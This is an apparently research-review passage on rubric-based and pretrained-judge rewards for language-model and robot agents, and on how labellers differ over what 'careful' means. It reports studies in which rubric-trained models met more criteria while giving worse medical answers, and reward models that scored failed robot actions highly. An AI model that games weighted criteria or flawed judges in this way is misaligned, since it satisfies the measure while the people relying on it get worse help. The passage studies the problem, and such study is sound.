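For language-model agents, developers increasingly write preferences as a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one at a time. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is the weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. General principles can guide the choice of criteria for each request. As in a concept bottleneck, people can inspect the names and weights, but a pretrained judge decides how well an answer meets each criterion,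 without training on labelled examples. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which a model trained on prompts with about seven criteria each. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the judge cost about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single answer.

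When a reward is a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, an agent can make up for a serious failure with many small successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this problem in medical advice. Models trained on such sums met more of the criteria, but their answers became less appropriate than before training when judged by doctors' separate criteria. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 came after 2,165 characters of other advice. To fix this, the paper groups the criteria into a few broader dimensions before combining them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about overall quality, as examiners do with test questions of differing difficulty. This raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method.

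### Whose meaning of "careful"?

All of these systems rely on a pretrained model, or a few labellers, to decide what a word means. This works fairly well for plain descriptions of visible things. *R³* (2026), a study of robots that reason in words, had three vision-language models and three people score 100 responses. The models agreed with the majority of the people on 90, 91 and 93 of them. The average person agreed on 94.7, but each person's own vote counted towards the majority, so the true gap between the models and people is probably smaller. Most of the responses on which one of the models disagreed with the majority were also ambiguous to people.

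Reward models make cruder errors when they score robot videos. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, giving a robot 5 out of 5 for opening a drawer that stayed closed, and 2 out of 5 when the robot did open it. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot that should have put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead, and four reward models scored it 4 or 5. An agent trained on such scores would earn little extra reward for moving the onion. Both papers present newly trained models that make fewer of these mistakes, so this part of the problem may shrink as models improve.

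The two people who labelled Kazantzidis's driving clips understood the instructions equally well but differed on what "careful" means. Among the pairs both of them answered, they disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. The second labeller tended to accept driving close to the edge of the road, whereas the first called it unsafe or skipped the question. The two resulting agents earned about the same reward and both kept off the grass almost entirely, but the second drove nearer the edge, because each had learned its own labeller's idea of safety. A pretrained model would apply a third definition, even if it perceived the clips more accurately, and the passenger might share none of the three.

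*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) represents a concept as a direction in a reward model's internal features, calculated from contrasting example texts that a language model wrote. Two language models given identical prompts wrote texts that led to different directions for the same concept. The paper advises researchers to report which model wrote the texts or to average over several models.

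A user's demonstration can help clarify an ambiguous command. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives a language model both and asks which parts of the situation the user meant. The model chose correctly 76.4% of the time, and the clarified commands led to better rewards for preferences that were not in the training data. When the model chose wrongly, the robot would act on the mistake unless somebody noticed.

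Showing the user the interpretation in words is one way to catch errors in it. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a study in which people described how a robot should move through pictured scenes, and language models turned their descriptions into rules and numerical settings with explanations. The participants then judged these, but no robot carried out the settings, and a person who approves the rule "keep a careful distance" may still dislike the distance the robot keeps.

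Checking behaviour or pictures is more reliable, provided the user sees the right ones. Even if the owner checks 30 pictures of the agent in the storage area and finds every label correct, the model could still miss up to 10% of such cases, and consistently missing even one may let the agent take the forbidden route again. PRESCA's causal hint could help choose the pictures. A pretrained model would then do most of the labelling, and the owner would check the pictures taken just before and after the agent picks up the broken ladder.
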